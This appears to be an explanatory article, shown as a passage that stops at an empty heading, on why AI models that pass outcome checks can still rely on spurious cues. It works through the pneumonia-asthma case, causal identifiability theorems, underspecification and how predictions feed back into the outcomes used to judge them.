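# Detecting wrong internal models in deployed AI systems that pass outcome checks

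## What an internal model is and what outcome checks measure

An AI system's internal model is what it has learned from past cases about how its inputs, its actions and the outcome it has to predict are connected. This knowledge need not sit in one identifiable place. Most testing consists of outcome checks, which compare the system's outputs with recorded results and do not examine the internal model. A system can pass these checks with a wrong internal model if it relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in the records. It then fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right answer.

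### The pneumonia model

The standard example comes from the mid-1990s, when a US project called Cost-Effective HealthCare set out to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its researchers had the records of 14,199 adult patients from 78 hospitals, and about 11% of the patients had died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from 9,847 of these cases and tested them on the other 4,352. For seven of the eight models, at most two patients died among the tenth of the test group rated safest, about 435 people.

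One method in the project produced readable if-then rules, and one of its rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a triage tool built on it might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. The team decided not to use its neural net, which was its most accurate model, and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical model in which a person can find and change the weight on asthma.

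The explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors said the rule was "probably" a true pattern. They suggested intensive care as one reason, and added that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account reports that anyone checked these reasons against treatment records.

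Researchers also disagree somewhat about what went wrong. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Cooper and colleagues had data only on inpatients, and they stated their assumption that the two estimates would agree for low-risk patients. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 paper for adjusting the asthma weight by hand when that assumption had failed. Caruana's view is close to theirs. He points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the same asthma pattern that makes the model dangerous for triage. So a checker has to establish the system's intended use before calling its internal model wrong.

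### Cues, confounders and interventions

A causal cue is an input feature that affects the outcome, or reflects something that does, through a mechanism that should hold in new conditions. The definition includes signs of disease as well as causes. *Feature salience* (2026), a study of how explanation methods rank features, contrasts a genetic mutation that makes a disease more likely with an anatomical structure that the disease alters. A model can safely use either as long as the biology does not change.

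A spurious cue, or shortcut, predicts the outcome only through a link that can break, such as one created by how people collected the data. Lasko and colleagues describe a dataset in which most of the sick patients come from one source and most of the healthy ones from another. The patients are numbered in order, so a model can predict illness from the patient ID.

The link is often a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) classify the asthma case, which is often taken for confounding, as ignored treatment. Asthma led to intensive care, which lowered the death rate, and the model didn't account for that care, so the explanation requires no hidden common cause. The low predicted risk still behaves like a shortcut, because it depends on an admission policy that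 the model's advice would change.

Van Geloven and colleagues use PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, as an example of true confounding. It estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs. Changing only the drug entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. The difference is probably due to earlier high blood pressure, which the model did not include. High blood pressure both led doctors to prescribe the drugs and raised the risk, so the lower estimate is not a reason for her to stop taking them.

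The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome Y among people for whom X holds. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervened to make X hold and left everything else to run as before. An invented population of 1,800 people, half of them with a history of high blood pressure, reproduces the PREDICT figures. Doctors give the drug to 700 of the 900 people with the history, and it cuts their risk from 16% to 12%. They also give it to 100 of the 900 without the history, and it cuts their risk from 6% to 4%.

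| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk among those who happen to be in this group, P(Y given X) | 88 of 800, or 11% | 80 of 1,000, or 8% |
| Risk if everyone were in this group, P(Y given do(X)) | 8% | 11% |

The lower row averages the rates for the two halves of the population, so 12% and 4% give 8%, and 16% and 6% give 11%. The drug helps everyone, but the people who take it fare worse than those who don't because most of them were already at high risk. A model whose output matches the upper row fits the records but leads to the opposite of the right advice.

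Links of this kind hold within an environment, which is a site, period, device or population where the conditions of data collection stay the same. Lasko and colleagues treat a site as a location in both time and space, so a hospital can become a new environment for its own model by changing its practice.

### What the usual scores measure

A small artificial case makes the common measures easy to compare. An outcome Y is "yes" in half of all cases. A causal cue C and a spurious cue S each agree with Y in 90% of cases, and the two cues are independent of each other once Y is known. One model uses only C, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when C is "yes" and 0.1 when C is "no".

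| Measure | What it computes | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases in which the yes/no answer is right | 90 of 100 cases, or 0.90 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case, with ties counting half | 0.81 + half of 0.18 = 0.90 |
| Brier score | Average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result (1 or 0); lower is better | 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 |
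| Calibration | Match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of the cases given 0.9, 90% are "yes" |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for a "yes" changes. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and perfect calibration produces a straight diagonal line.

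Each measure misses some kinds of error. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) shows this for accuracy, using the pneumonia data. The paper's most accurate rule set was right for 89.9% of the test patients, but of the 451 patients who died, it labelled only 29 high-risk. Labelling every patient low-risk would have been right for 89.6%. The clinicians wanted no more than 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die, and a rule set that met this limit was 44.6% accurate.

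AUROC depends only on ranking, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. A model that gave each pneumonia patient the average risk of 11% would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between patients.

Using all four together covers these gaps but not the limit they share, which is that each compares outputs with results recorded in a particular environment. A model that uses S in place of C gets the same four results in the table. Even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset need not have learned the process that produced the labels, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out.

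If the S model is moved to a hospital where S agrees with Y only half the time, it still outputs 0.9 whenever S is "yes", but only 50% of those cases are positive, and its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.41. Its calibration curve was accurate at the old hospital, so this is a case of hidden miscalibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies now but would be wrong under an intervention or in a changed environment. An internal model can be miscalibrated in this sense even when its calibration curve is perfect. Recalibrating on the old data would not help, because those data contain no calibration error to correct.

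### Reliance and cause

The statement that a model has learned a shortcut contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the model relies on a certain cue. Reliance is the degree to which the output changes when someone changes the cue and holds everything else fixed. Because reliance is a property of the model, a checker can test it with an input intervention, which means setting a feature of the input to a chosen value and observing the output. The second claim is that the cue is spurious. Running the model cannot establish this, because it depends on facts about patients, hospitals or whatever else the system deals with.

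*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that an explanation of a model's predictions can credit a feature the model never received. The researchers trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people, and deliberately left out body mass index. They then explained its predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. One version of the method sets input features to chosen values and breaks their correlation with the rest. It correctly gave body mass index no credit. Another version keeps the correlations found in the data, and it gave body mass index credit because heavier people differ in waist size and the other inputs.

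Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The version that keeps correlations identified more of the 40 than the version that sets inputs. But it still works from correlation, so a biologist can use its ranking to choose which genes to test, but not as a substitute for testing them.

Researchers write "do" both for changing a model's input and for changing what that input describes, although setting a patient's asthma field to "no" does not cure the patient's asthma. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, calls confusing these attributions with causal effects "a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains".

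The pneumonia work has an example of each question being answered while the other remains open. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues built a model that displays the contribution of every feature, or pair of features, as a graph, so anyone could see what it relied on. Asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk, and the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. The graph could not show whether the jump at 67 came from retirement, a quirk of the sample or something else, and Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the model causally.

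The doctors had a plausible explanation for why asthma went with survival, but the team only inferred that the old neural net used this pattern, because the rule learner had found it. They could have measured the net's reliance on it directly by running the net twice on the same patient, once with asthma recorded and once without. That test would not have removed their larger worry about patterns nobody had thought to look for. They gave the example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the net might have learned to recommend sending them home.

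Evidence on the causal question comes from experiments, varied environments or domain knowledge. *Feature salience* notes that neither trained models nor the usual explanation methods can distinguish causal features from confounded ones, so human experts have to decide. Experiments provide stronger evidence but are often hard to run. When a patient is treated in hospital, there is no record of how they would have fared at home, and *Prediction under interventions* (2023) describes this missing outcome as the fundamental difficulty in testing predictions about treatment choices. Cooper and colleagues rejected randomly assigning patients to home or hospital as unethical. They proposed giving the model's advice to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

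### The order of work and the access it needs

A checker normally starts with the outcome record, because it already exists, and then lists the features that could serve as shortcuts. The checker can change those features in the input to test whether the system relies on them, and compare sites and periods to test whether the features' links to the outcome hold elsewhere. If the system's internals are open, the checker can also read and alter them. Some of these checks need to continue after release because environments change. Which checks are possible depends on how much access the checker has.

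| Access | What a checker can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only: stored inputs, outputs and results | Compute the scores by site, period and subgroup; look for features that track the outputs or the errors | Where performance drops, and which cues deserve suspicion |
| Queries: running the model on chosen inputs | Change one cue and hold the rest fixed | Reliance on any cue that the checker can name and edit cleanly |
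| Activations: the numbers a neural network computes inside itself while processing an input | Train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations; overwrite or remove part of them during a run, which is an internal intervention | Whether the property is recoverable inside the network, and whether changing the activations changes the output |
| Control over deployment | Run the system at chosen sites, or randomise who receives its advice | What using the system does to outcomes, and whether a cue's link survives a change of conditions |

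Being able to query a model, rather than only read its logs, matters most for finding out which features the model relies on. Logs show which features accompany high predictions, but the model may not use those features at all. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for estimating feature importance from data and predictions alone, and acknowledges that explanations faithful to the model itself are "simply unavailable" without access to it.

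More access to a model does not bring more knowledge of the world. An engineer who has every activation but data from only one hospital can establish exactly how a network uses the asthma entry and still not know what would happen to asthmatics at home. An outsider who has only logs from twenty hospitals, some of which treat asthmatics as outpatients, may be better placed to find out.

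## Why good outcomes cannot show which structure a model uses

Even complete and accurate outcome records from a single environment may not show which cues a model uses. The artificial case with causal cue C and spurious cue S is small enough to work out in full.

### The two-cue example

Take 200 cases from one hospital, 100 with the outcome "yes" and 100 with "no". Because each cue independently agrees with the outcome in 90% of cases, 81 of the 100 "yes" cases have "yes" on both cues. Another 9 have "yes" on C alone, 9 on S alone and 1 on neither. The "no" cases split the same way, with "no" in place of "yes".

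| C | S | Outcome "yes" | Outcome "no" | Share "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 81 | 1 | 98.8% |
| yes | no | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| no | yes | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| no | no | 1 | 81 | 1.2% |

As before, a model that reads only C and one that reads only S are each right in 90% of cases, with a Brier score of 0.09 and perfect calibration.

A model that reads both cues can output the shares in the last column. Like the models with one cue, it is perfectly calibrated, and it is right in 90% of cases if it guesses whenever the cues disagree. However, its Brier score is better. It is 0.055 overall, with an average squared error of 0.012 in the 164 cases where the cues agree and 0.25 in the other 36. Its AUROC is 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the models with one cue.

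Accuracy doesn't distinguish the three models, and the one that relies partly on the shortcut scores best on finer measures. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest Brier score will therefore choose it over the model that uses only C. That choice is reasonable for that hospital, because S does help predict the outcome there.

Now suppose the hospital changes a routine, and S agrees with the outcome only half the time, as a coin toss would.

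| Model reads | Brier before | Brier after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 90% | 90% |
| S only | 0.09 | 0.41 | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 0.055 | 0.17 | 90% | 70% |

The model that reads both cues is now overconfident when they agree. It still outputs 0.988 when both are "yes", but only 90% of those patients have the outcome. When the cues disagree, it still outputs 0.5, and half of those patients overall still have the outcome. The model therefore looks well calibrated at 0.5, although C alone would now correctly predict the outcome for 90% of them.

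A smaller change in the link between S and the outcome might do no harm. The model that uses both cues still outperforms the one that uses only C as long as S agrees with the outcome in at least about 78% of cases. A developer with good reason to expect only small changes could reasonably keep the shortcut.

### What the log can still show

If a log also records S, and S sometimes disagrees with C, the outcomes can show whether a model relies on the shortcut. The cues disagree in 36 of the 200 cases, where the S model follows S and the C model follows C. Each model is right in half of these cases, so their overall scores are equal, but splitting the log by S distinguishes them.

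If the log doesn't include S, comparing outputs with outcomes can't identify it, because the S model and the C model produce the same numbers of right and wrong answers at the same levels of confidence. A checker with a record of C could see that the S model's outputs differ from C in 18% of cases and infer that something other than C drives them, but couldn't tell what it is.

The situation is worse if S always agrees with C. If a hospital puts a coloured wristband on every patient with a certain symptom and on nobody else, a model that reads the wristband and a model that reads the symptom give the same output for every patient. A log of a million patients is no more useful for telling them apart than a log of 200. To distinguish the models, someone has to put a wristband on a patient without the symptom, or find a hospital that doesn't use wristbands.

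Knowing which cue a model relies on also does not show which cue is causal. In the table of 200 cases, swapping the labels C and S leaves the counts unchanged. Any rule that picks the causal cue from those counts alone would pick the same column before and after the swap, so it would be wrong under one of the two labelings.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Different causal structures can produce that table. In one, C is exposure to an infection that leads to the outcome, and S is a stamp that clerks usually put on the files of people who have the outcome. In another, S is the exposure and C is the stamp. In a third, the outcome is a disease and both cues are symptoms of it.

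| World | Chance of "yes" if someone sets C to "yes" | Chance of "yes" if someone sets S to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| C leads to the outcome, which leads to S | 90% | 50% |
| S leads to the outcome, which leads to C | 50% | 90% |
| The outcome leads to both | 50% | 50% |

Intervening has different results in the three worlds, even though their records are the same. In the third world, both count as causal cues because they are signs of the disease, although changing a symptom does not cure the disease.

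Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published the general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, in 2022. It concerns Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, or P(Y|X); intervention, or P(Y|do(X)); and counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Richens and Everitt (2024) summarise the relevant part in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*: complete knowledge of the associations is almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

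"Almost never" has an exact meaning. A causal model has numerical parameters, such as the probability of an outcome given its causes, so each possible model is a point in a space of parameters. For some models, observational records are enough to answer every intervention question, but these models form a set of measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space. Similarly, a line drawn across a square has infinitely many points, but a point chosen at random from the square has zero probability of landing on it.

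The theorem means that records nearly always leave some intervention question open, but an analyst may still be able to answer a particular question by adding an assumption. The earlier calculation found the blood pressure drug's effect from records alone, but only because a history of high blood pressure was the sole confounder in the invented population. Even when the data can't determine the right structure, a model may have learned it by luck or because its designers built some knowledge into it.

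### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described the same problem in working machine-learning systems. They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good test scores. They worried that developers treat these models as interchangeable even though the models may behave very differently in use.

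The researchers trained the same network on the same data several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. They kept performance on ordinary test data equal and then compared the copies on stress tests. Some tests measured performance within subgroups, some used data that differed from the training data in a known way, and some changed one feature of an input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't.

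The important measure was how much the copies differed from one another. If the training data had pointed to the wrong cue, every copy should have failed in the same way. Different failures would show that the data were consistent with more than one cue and that the random seed determined which one each copy used. D'Amour and colleagues examined three simple examples, including one from medical genomics, and four deep learning case studies, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They found evidence of underspecification in every application.

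They distinguished this from what they called structural failure, where the best possible model on the training data has to use the shortcut. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks around the lesions. Doctors had drawn the marks on lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes based on information that wasn't in the picture, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

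Both kinds of failure occur in the two-cue example. When S sometimes disagrees with C, the best predictor uses both, so every well-trained copy will contain the shortcut. When S always agrees with C, the data don't favor either cue. Retraining with different seeds can reveal the problem only in the second case, and even then it may fail, because one cue may be easier to learn and all the copies may use it. A checker shouldn't take agreement between copies as evidence that they have the right structure.

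Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, searched for alternative models instead of relying on random seeds to produce them. They trained several networks together with a penalty that pushed each one to respond to different changes in the input. When answering questions about photographs, three networks trained this way gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data. Maps of the image regions that influenced each answer suggested that the networks relied on different visual clues.

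They also tried to measure underspecification as the share of all possible models that fit the data equally well but disagree with one another on new kinds of input. Taken literally, this definition doesn't work for yes/no questions, since at least two of any three models must give the same answer to a given input. The number of different models that their method can train is a more useful measure. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the definition: without further assumptions, developers can't use performance on data like the training data to determine which model will do best under new conditions.

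### Does outcome reward entrench a wrong model?

Outcome checks fail to penalise shortcuts, and Chang (2026) argues in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that training on outcomes also reinforces them. When an agent reaches the right answer with a wrong causal model, the reward strengthens whatever produced the answer, including the wrong model. Over many successes, the agent relies more on the wrong model, and its performance stays high until the environment changes. Chang calls the lucky success "Aleatoric Success" and the resulting loop "Aleatoric Entrenchment".

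Chang gives the example of a warehouse where packages on red shelves fall with probability 0.7. Activity at a loading dock causes the falls and also determines where the red shelves stand. Putting a red shelf far from the dock lowers the probability to 0.1, so an agent that had concluded "red shelves cause falls" would be wrong by 0.6. Chang treats the 0.1 as the result of making a shelf red, which is slightly loose because the example also moves the shelf away from the dock. In his causal diagram, colour has no effect, so making shelves red without moving them would not change their risk.

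The two-cue example supports only part of the argument. If the reward depends on accuracy alone, the S model gets the same reward as the C model or the model that reads both, so training does not push it to change. If the reward depends on the Brier score, an S model can improve by taking C into account, and training should push it to do so. The same reward pushes a C model to use S. Outcome reward would then correct half of the S model's mistake and introduce half of it into the C model, which is harmful but does not increasingly entrench the wrong structure.

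Chang tested six language models, the newest released in December 2025, on 1,360 short scenarios from a benchmark called CausalT5K. The scenarios cover medicine, economics, history, sports and daily life. Each describes a correlation that seems to support a causal claim, and the model has to judge whether the claim is valid. The correct answer is always "no", because of a confounder or some other bias. When a model answered incorrectly, Chang either asked whether it was sure or told it that its answer was wrong and supplied a critique.

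| Model | Wrong "yes" answers | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.9% | too few errors | too few errors |

Chang leaves the results of the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, out of the main comparison. He concludes that even advanced models still confuse correlation with causation, and that they resist general challenges to their mistakes but respond much better to specific criticism of their reasoning.

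The results are weaker evidence than they look for Chang's view that the fault comes from the way language models learn, because GPT-5.2 failed in only about 50 of the 1,360 scenarios. This low failure rate isn't good evidence of causal understanding either, because a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The benchmark can't distinguish a model that reasons well about causes from one that habitually rejects causal claims.

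The critique came from the benchmark's own answer key, and each question had two possible answers, so telling a model that its "yes" was wrong gave it the right answer. Chang acknowledges that his correction rates measure how well a model accepts a correction, not whether it could find the error itself. They may not even measure that, because the models may simply have deferred to the critic. All six accepted the claim that government monetary policy caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, which the key marks as invalid because of survivorship bias. All six changed their answer after the critique, although Chang grants that the mechanism they had described was real.

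A smaller problem is that Chang marks three of the labels for review, all from the six scenarios that every model got wrong. For one of them, on grain price caps, the key's explanation describes the mechanism that would make the claim valid. It is also unclear which model had the lowest error rate, because the paper's results refer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but its list of model versions gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

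More seriously, the experiment doesn't test entrenchment. Because Chang questioned finished models and trained none of them on outcome reward, he couldn't observe whether success strengthens a wrong causal model. His formal definition of success with a wrong model is also very loose. It requires only that the agent's model be incorrect and give the right answer a nonzero probability, so almost any imperfect model qualifies, including one that guesses at random.

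His proposed remedy is more convincing than his evidence for the problem. He would have an agent predict the results of its own actions, compare the predictions with what happens, and penalise wrong predictions even when the task succeeds. An agent that put red shelves in random places would soon discover its mistake. The remedy works by adding evidence from interventions, which an outcome log lacks.

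### What success under many conditions implies

Good outcomes are much stronger evidence when they come from enough different conditions. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy. If regret is zero under every intervention in the range, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the reward. If regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

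The proof works by finding the conditions under which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must bet "yes" or "no" on whether an outcome will happen. It can't see C, but it is told that C will be set to "yes" in a certain share of cases and to "no" in the rest. If the outcome is 90% likely when C is "yes" and 30% likely when C is "no", the best bet switches from "no" to "yes" when the share passes one third. An observer who sees the switch at one third learns how the two probabilities are related, and can learn the rest from other mixtures of interventions.

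The assumptions are demanding:

- The interventions must cover every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't see, and all mixtures of them.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This fits a classifier whose predictions nobody acts on, but not a triage tool.
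- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and a few finely balanced environments are exceptions, again of measure zero.

An ordinary evaluation meets almost none of these conditions. It typically averages performance over cases from one or a few environments and changes no hidden variables. In the two-cue example, a test at the original hospital covers only the situation in which nothing has changed. The theorem is still useful to a checker because it implies that a model without an approximately correct causal structure must do badly under some intervention in the range. For the S model, making S random is one such intervention, but the theorem doesn't identify which intervention to try on a real system.

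A companion result covers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. They show that its choices determine a model of the environment's transitions, meaning the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action. The error in each estimated probability is at most

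√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a true probability of 0.5 and the agent's success rate is at most 10% below the best possible, the error limit is about 0.11 at 50 sub-goals and 0.03 at 500. At two sub-goals, the limit is 0.75, which is too large to rule out any value. The method again uses choices, this time by offering the agent a goal it can reach in either of two ways. The agent's choice indicates which one it is more likely to complete.

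Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees everything relevant. They tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average. It became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

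An agent that pursues only goals that its next action settles needs no model of transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even rough bounds on those probabilities from its behaviour. Most medical prediction systems give one answer per patient and don't pursue a sequence of goals. An agent can also be competent at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It can plan well if it knows how they change together after each action, as long as nobody alters the link between them.

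*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to work out which environment they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each when it reaches that situation. But it might only need to remember which environment it is in. Yamin and colleagues need further assumptions about the agent's memory to recover any transition probabilities from it. Similarly, a system that works well at five known hospitals may have learned to recognise the hospitals, which would be little help at a sixth.

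### Does scale remove the problem?

Many researchers expect larger models and more varied data to solve much of this problem. People learn most of what they know about causes by reading rather than by running experiments, and the vast text used to train a language model also describes experiments. From that text, the model can learn general principles, such as the difference between correlation and causation, and millions of particular facts. A large network can also infer a common cause that its data never mention. A shortcut that works only in some places needs a growing list of exceptions, so training that pushes a model to summarise very diverse data should eventually favour the real mechanism because it is simpler.

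Chang's figures fit this view to some extent, since the share of wrong answers fell from 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3.7% for GPT-5.2. Richens and Everitt also suggest that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. They add that this incentive is not enough if the training data can't distinguish the true causal model from its rivals.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the strongest form of the opposing view, that scale does not remove the basic limit, but he goes too far. He writes that the inability to get from association to intervention "is not a limitation of data volume or model capacity", and that it confines virtually all current large language models to association. However, a written report of a randomised trial contains the result of an intervention, even if the model that reads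 it has never intervened in anything. Much of the conclusion of Fokoué's main theorem also comes from its definitions. He defines a spurious feature as one whose relation to the outcome changes in some environment, which more or less implies that a model using it will do worse somewhere.

Teney and colleagues argue that robust models often need knowledge of the particular task, which "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures". Data from several environments, or altered examples that separate cues that usually occur together, can supply some of the missing knowledge, but more of the same kind of data won't.

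Diverse data can help a lot in the two-cue example. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of cases from the original hospital and from one where S is random, without recording which hospital each case came from. S now agrees with the outcome in 70% of cases. The best predictor for the combined data still uses S, but less than before. It outputs 0.95 when both cues are "yes" and 0.79 when only C is. At the hospital where S is random, its Brier score is 0.097, an improvement from 0.17 and close to the 0.09 of the model that uses only C.

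Adding the second hospital therefore removed most of the damage. Adding more cases from the same two hospitals would only make the estimates of 0.95 and 0.79 more precise. As long as S is useful on average over the training data, a model can reduce its average error by using S, even if it has also learned everything there is to know about C.

A larger network might do even better by inferring the hospital from other details, such as the style of the notes, and using S only where it works. This would lower its average Brier score on the combined data from 0.084 to 0.072. But the improvement depends on telling the two hospitals apart, and at a third the network would have no evidence about whether S works. Retraining on cases from the third hospital would help there, though the network might also learn that hospital's own shortcuts.

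Scale probably improves what models know about causes in general, as the optimists argue, but the sceptics are right that this doesn't guarantee which cues a model uses for a given prediction. A language model may explain confounding correctly and still rely on the wristband when it predicts who is ill. Its score on a causal reasoning benchmark doesn't show whether it does.

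## When decisions based on the model change the outcomes it is judged by

The two-cue example assumed that the logged outcomes would have been the same without the model. This is often untrue once people act on a system's outputs, so a checker's first step is to find out how the outcome record came about.

Predictions can change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performativity. For example, a lender might charge high interest to borrowers whom a model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026, *Actions Have Consequences*). Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem known as selective labels. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Medicine has an older version called verification bias, in which the result of a diagnostic test influences whether the patient has the biopsy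 that would show if the test was right (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

The two problems overlap when a prediction leads to treatment, because nobody then sees what would have happened without treatment, which may be what the model was meant to predict.

### How a correct model can fail the check

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 40% risk of a serious infection if untreated. Treatment halves the risk. Clinicians treat 800 of the flagged patients. Assume for now that their choice doesn't depend on how ill each patient is.

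| Flagged patients | Number | Risk | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Untreated | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |

A calibration curve compares the predicted 40% with the observed 24%, so the correct model appears to overstate the risk. If a developer refits the model to the new data, it outputs 24% and passes the check. But 24% is the risk when clinicians treat four patients in five. A clinician who reads 24% as the risk without treatment underestimates that risk by 16 percentage points.

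If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the refitted model puts the whole group below that threshold. Clinicians stop treating them, and infections rise from 240 to 400. The next refit restores the 40% estimate, treatment resumes, and the cycle repeats. As in the pneumonia case, the right estimate depends on its intended use, and 24% would be correct for planning how many beds the hospital needs.

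A model built to predict untreated risk may therefore score worse on outcome checks. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) discusses models whose developers fix the effect of a treatment at its causal value instead of estimating it from the records. This makes them less accurate, because the fixed value differs from the one that predicts best. For blood pressure drugs, the two values often have opposite signs, as in the PREDICT example. The paper proposes a purely predictive model to estimate risk at the first visit, assuming current treatment continues, and a separate model to handle later changes in treatment.

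### How a harmful model can pass it

Good scores after release can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is withholding radiotherapy from the patients who benefited most from it.

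In a hypothetical hospital, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model's AUROC is 0.60 while the hospital treats everyone. It rises to 0.71 when the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, because their survival rate halves, which widens the gap between the two groups.

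Conversely, a beneficial model can score worse once people act on its predictions. Suppose the infection example also includes 1,000 unflagged patients with a 10% risk. Treating 800 of the flagged patients prevents 160 infections but lowers the model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means when the model uses one yes/no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

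| Earlier policy | New policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those likely to have a good outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those likely to have a good outcome | Harm | Benefit |

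Few hospitals start from such a uniform policy, so the table is of limited use for diagnosis. But it proves that a rise or fall in AUROC can mean different things in different cases.

They also prove that a model in this setting can be well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it only if its use changed no outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because it changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. The result is less strict for models with many features, which could stay calibrated if harm to some patients cancelled out benefit to others with the same predicted risk.

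### Predictions made after treatment begins

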